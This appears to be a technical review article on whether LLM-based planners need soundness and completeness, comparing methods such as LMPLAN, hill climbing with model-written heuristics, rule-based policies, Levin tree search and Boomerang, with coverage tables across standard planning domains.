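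LMPLAN makes every policy sound by restricting it to applicable actions. Ordinary code lists these actions, and if the policy picks anything else, LMPLAN substitutes a random action from the list. It continues until the state satisfies the goal or no action is applicable, so any plan it returns is valid. But a policy that keeps moving the same block back and forth will never finish.

The value function guides a greedy best-first search. If it returns infinity, LMPLAN uses a large number instead, so the search never discards a state and is complete whenever the number of states is finite. LMPLAN can also combine the value function and the policy in one search that alternates between two queues. One queue holds all the successors found, and the other holds only the states that the policy recommends. This search is also complete because the first queue eventually covers every reachable state.

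The team tested 90 tasks in each of ten competition domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GB per task:

| Domain | LAMA | Value function | Policy | Both in one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 61 | 33 | 90 | 36 |
| Childsnack | 35 | 15 | 11 | 19 |
| Ferry | 68 | 59 | 90 | 66 |
| Floortile | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Miconic | 90 | 63 | 90 | 72 |
| Rovers | 67 | 32 | 12 | 35 |
| Satellite | 89 | 60 | 90 | 62 |
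| Sokoban | 40 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| Spanner | 30 | 46 | 90 | 47 |
| Transport | 66 | 55 | 90 | 51 |
| Total | 557 | 397 | 563 | 424 |

The policies, the only incomplete method in the table, solved the most tasks. Using the training tasks to choose between the policy alone and the combined search for each domain raised the total to 630.

Chen and colleagues conclude that soundness is important for performance but "completeness is not always necessary". Their table supports the claim about completeness, but it can't test the claim about soundness because every method in it is sound. For the claim about soundness, Chen and colleagues rely on older studies in which language models wrote plans directly and did badly. Corrêa and colleagues have since found that frontier models, which are not sound, solve about as many tasks as LAMA when VAL discards their invalid plans.

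The policies' plans for several Transport tasks cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because the policies chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

### The same heuristic with and without completeness

A policy and a value function are different programs, so LMPLAN's results don't isolate the effect of completeness. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, provide a cleaner comparison. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 25 heuristics per domain, kept the best one, and used it in two kinds of search. Greedy best-first search is complete on these tasks. Hill climbing is not: it moves to a successor with a lower estimate, never goes back, and gives up if there is no such successor. Each search had five minutes per task:

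| Domain (90 tasks each) | Best-first search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 84 | 90 |
| Childsnack | 58 | 70 |
| Ferry | 67 | 71 |
| Floortile | 30 | 0 |
| Miconic | 83 | 7 |
| Rovers | 44 | 12 |
| Satellite | 57 | 60 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 0 |
| Spanner | 66 | 79 |
| Transport | 54 | 41 |
| Total | 573 | 430 |

Hill climbing did better in five domains, by a total of 38 tasks, and worse in the other five, by a total of 181.

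The team then asked the model for heuristics that never leave hill climbing stuck. A program followed every path of falling estimates on the training tasks and sent any state with no better successor back to the model. In one Blocksworld task, A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. The first heuristic estimated 4 steps at the start and 5 after the hand picked up either block, so hill climbing stopped immediately. The revised heuristic accounts for A and C blocking each other. It estimates 6 at the start and 5 after the hand picks up either block.

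With the revised heuristics, hill climbing solved 623 tasks on average, 50 more than the complete search had solved with the original ones. Only one of 2,700 test runs got stuck, and the others found a plan or ran out of time. But with FF, the standard heuristic, hill climbing solved only 30 tasks, while best-first search solved 298. Whether an incomplete search works therefore depends mostly on how good its heuristic is.

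### Where policies fail outright

LMPLAN's policies solved no tasks in Floortile and Sokoban and very few in Childsnack and Rovers. A better language model can fix most of these failures. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote policies as sets of rules. Policies that never backtrack solved all 810 test tasks in nine of the same ten domains.

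The exception was Sokoban, where a policy faces a more fundamental limit. Suppose a policy solved every solvable task in a domain, in a number of steps and a time per step that grew only polynomially with the task's size. Running it would then show in polynomial time whether a plan exists, because it would reach the goal exactly when there is one. In some domains this question is NP-hard, so such a policy would prove that P = NP. If P and NP are different, as nearly everyone believes, every polynomial-time policy for these domains fails on some solvable tasks, regardless of which model wrote it.

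Drexler and colleagues therefore let the model mark the decisions that need search. In Sokoban, for example, a rule may be "choose a box to push", and the program tries another box if the first choice fails. A separate check proves that every run ends after a polynomial number of steps. The program needs little memory because it stores only its current path, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of choices.

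They tested these policies on the competition tasks and on Autoscale, a larger collection, against LAMA and two other planners:

| Test tasks | Policies | LAMA | BFWS | Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, nine domains without choices (810) | 810 | 521 | 463 | 586 |
| Competition, Sokoban (90) | 40 | 41 | 46 | 44 |
| Autoscale, 23 domains without choices (690) | 676 | 513 | 404 | 531 |
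| Autoscale, ten domains with choices (300) | 183 | 193 | 201 | 237 |

The policies won easily where the model found a strategy that needs no search. In the ten Autoscale domains with choices, they did slightly worse than LAMA overall, though results varied widely by domain. They solved 30 of 30 woodworking tasks, against 16 for Levitron, but only 3 of 30 Sokoban tasks, against 27. So the finding that completeness is often unnecessary holds up well on tasks with a simple strategy, but not on tasks where a planner has to try alternatives.

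### Using a model's advice without losing completeness

As with heuristics, a model's advice leaves a search complete if it changes only the order in which the search explores states. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) presents an algorithm, now usually called Levin tree search, that does this with a policy that assigns a probability to every action. It always continues from the state with the lowest value of

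depth / probability,

where the probability is the product of the policy's probabilities along the path. The value for a goal state is also an upper limit on how many states the search expands before it reaches a goal. If a six-step plan has probability 0.9 at each step, the limit is 6 / 0.9⁶, or about 11 states. At 0.5 per step it is 384, and at 0.1 it is six million. Bad advice can make the search hopelessly slow, but the limit stays finite as long as no action has probability zero.

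Language models also give every possible continuation some probability, but there are far too many to list. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) therefore samples a few at each point. Its limit then applies only to the sampled part of the tree. If the samples miss every correct answer, the search can't find one. The search also stops at the first finished answer, which may be wrong.

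Another option is to alternate between the model's method and an unguided complete search. If the complete search needs t seconds by itself and gets half the processor time, it finishes within 2t seconds. Completeness then at most doubles the running time, provided there is enough memory. LMPLAN's combined search did much worse than this in Blocksworld, where it solved 36 tasks and the policy alone solved 90. This is probably because it puts both methods into one search, which has to generate and evaluate every successor even when the policy is right. Running them as separate programs would avoid this.

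A planner can also try a fast method first and fall back on a complete one, as Hoffmann and Nebel's planner does in *The FF Planning System* (2001). FF starts with a form of hill climbing that looks several steps ahead for a better state. If this fails, which usually happens quickly, FF starts again from the initial state with greedy best-first search. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2003) explains that this second search must also consider actions that look unhelpful, which hill climbing ignores. Hoffmann and Nebel tried randomly restarting the hill climbing instead, but every attempt ran into the same problems. Repeated sampling from a language model can fail in the same way, as it did on the TravelPlanner requests that remained unsolved after 800 tries.

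### LLM4Inspire and LLM4Predict

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inspire or Predict?*, call their planner "conditionally complete". It splits the goal into parts, orders them, and gives them to Fast Downward one at a time. In one of their examples, the three-block task from the first section, the planner detects that C is in the way, moves it off A, and then achieves on(B, C) and on(A, B) in that order.

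If Fast Downward runs out of time on one part, DeepSeek-R1 helps in one of two ways. In LLM4Inspire, it picks the next action from a list of applicable ones. In LLM4Predict, it proposes an intermediate state, and Fast Downward looks for a plan to reach it. The planner then tries the original part again from the new state.

The completeness theorem assumes that the program removes all conflicts between parts of the goal, that repeated splitting eventually produces parts that Fast Downward can solve, and that time and splitting are unlimited. It therefore assumes most of its conclusion, because the hard part is showing that a model's suggestions lead to solvable parts.

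The algorithm doesn't meet these assumptions, because it allows about ten rounds of help for each part before reporting failure, and it never backtracks. In Spanner, for example, the model could send the worker down the one-way corridor without enough spanners, and every later attempt would fail although the original task was solvable. Yu and colleagues suspect that LLM4Predict sometimes undoes parts of the goal it has already achieved, which would make the final plan invalid. Checking the whole plan with VAL would catch such invalid plans, and running a complete planner on the original task after a failure would restore completeness.

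With three minutes per task, not counting calls to the model, the methods solved:

| Method | Blocksworld (50) | Logistics (42) | Depot (22) | Mystery (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 26 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| Splitting the goal, no model | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 |
| LLM4Inspire | 37 | 42 | 17 | 15 |
| LLM4Predict | 49 | 42 | 19 | 15 |

Most of the improvement came from splitting the goal, which needs no language model. The first row also makes Fast Downward look weak because the team ran it in a mode that guarantees the shortest plan. That guarantee takes much more search than completeness does.

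### When every step of search is expensive

Testing one robot action may require a slow simulation of the robot's movements, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues limited each planner to 20 tests per task. Their method, Boomerang, has GPT-4 Turbo write a whole plan, tests it up to the first error, and asks for a new plan with the results in the prompt. Boomerang solved 78% of 600 Blocksworld tasks, compared with 63% for the best classical planner. In Logistics, it solved 82%, compared with 5%.

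Two methods that used the model to guide a tree search solved only 37% and 29% of the Blocksworld tasks. The one that solved 29% kept just two states at each level, which made it incomplete without making it faster.

The ranking depends entirely on the limit. In experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues without a limit, Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks, each in well under a second. Twenty tests are too few for a complete search to benefit from its completeness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that testing an action took little time in their experiments, so their results show what would happen with a slow simulator rather than an actual reduction in time.

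A proven bound limits how many impossible actions Boomerang tests before it finds a plan, but the proof assumes that the model learns from each result as a perfect statistician would. In practice, Boomerang often proposed the same failed plan again on long tasks.

### Is completeness worth paying for?

One argument for completeness is that coverage counts every task equally, even though some matter more than others. A planner for a power grid might solve all the routine tasks but find no plan for restoring power after an unusual fault, when operators need one most. An incomplete method may fail on such a task no matter how long it runs.

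A complete search can also show that no valid plan exists. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a system that plans which software tools to call, for instance to look up a city and fetch its weather forecast. When a language model replaces the search, the system still checks every plan, but a failure means only that the model didn't produce a valid one, not that the request is impossible.

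People who would drop completeness can reply that failing to find a plan proves nothing until the search finishes, so the guarantee has no value to someone who needs an answer sooner. In experiments by Eriksson and colleagues, Fast Downward proved only about 30% of 702 unsolvable tasks unsolvable within 30 minutes. On the rest, a complete planner left the user as uncertain as an incomplete one would have.

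Users usually don't have to choose between a fast method and a complete planner, though. Keeping a complete planner as a fallback adds little time when the fast method succeeds, and alternating between the two at most doubles the complete planner's time. Giving up completeness makes sense mainly when even that takes too long, as with a slow simulator, or when the task has no formal description to search.

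It is still unclear how often the fallback helps, because these studies mostly report coverage at a single time limit and on solvable tasks. Researchers could test this by giving two systems the same policy and equal time. After a failure, one would get another policy from the model and the other would start a complete search. The tasks should include some with irreversible mistakes and some that are provably unsolvable, and the results should cover time limits from a second to a day. If the first system stopped improving after a few minutes while the second kept solving tasks and proving others unsolvable, completeness would be worth having for anyone who can wait. If both stopped improving at the same point, completeness would make no practical difference on those tasks.
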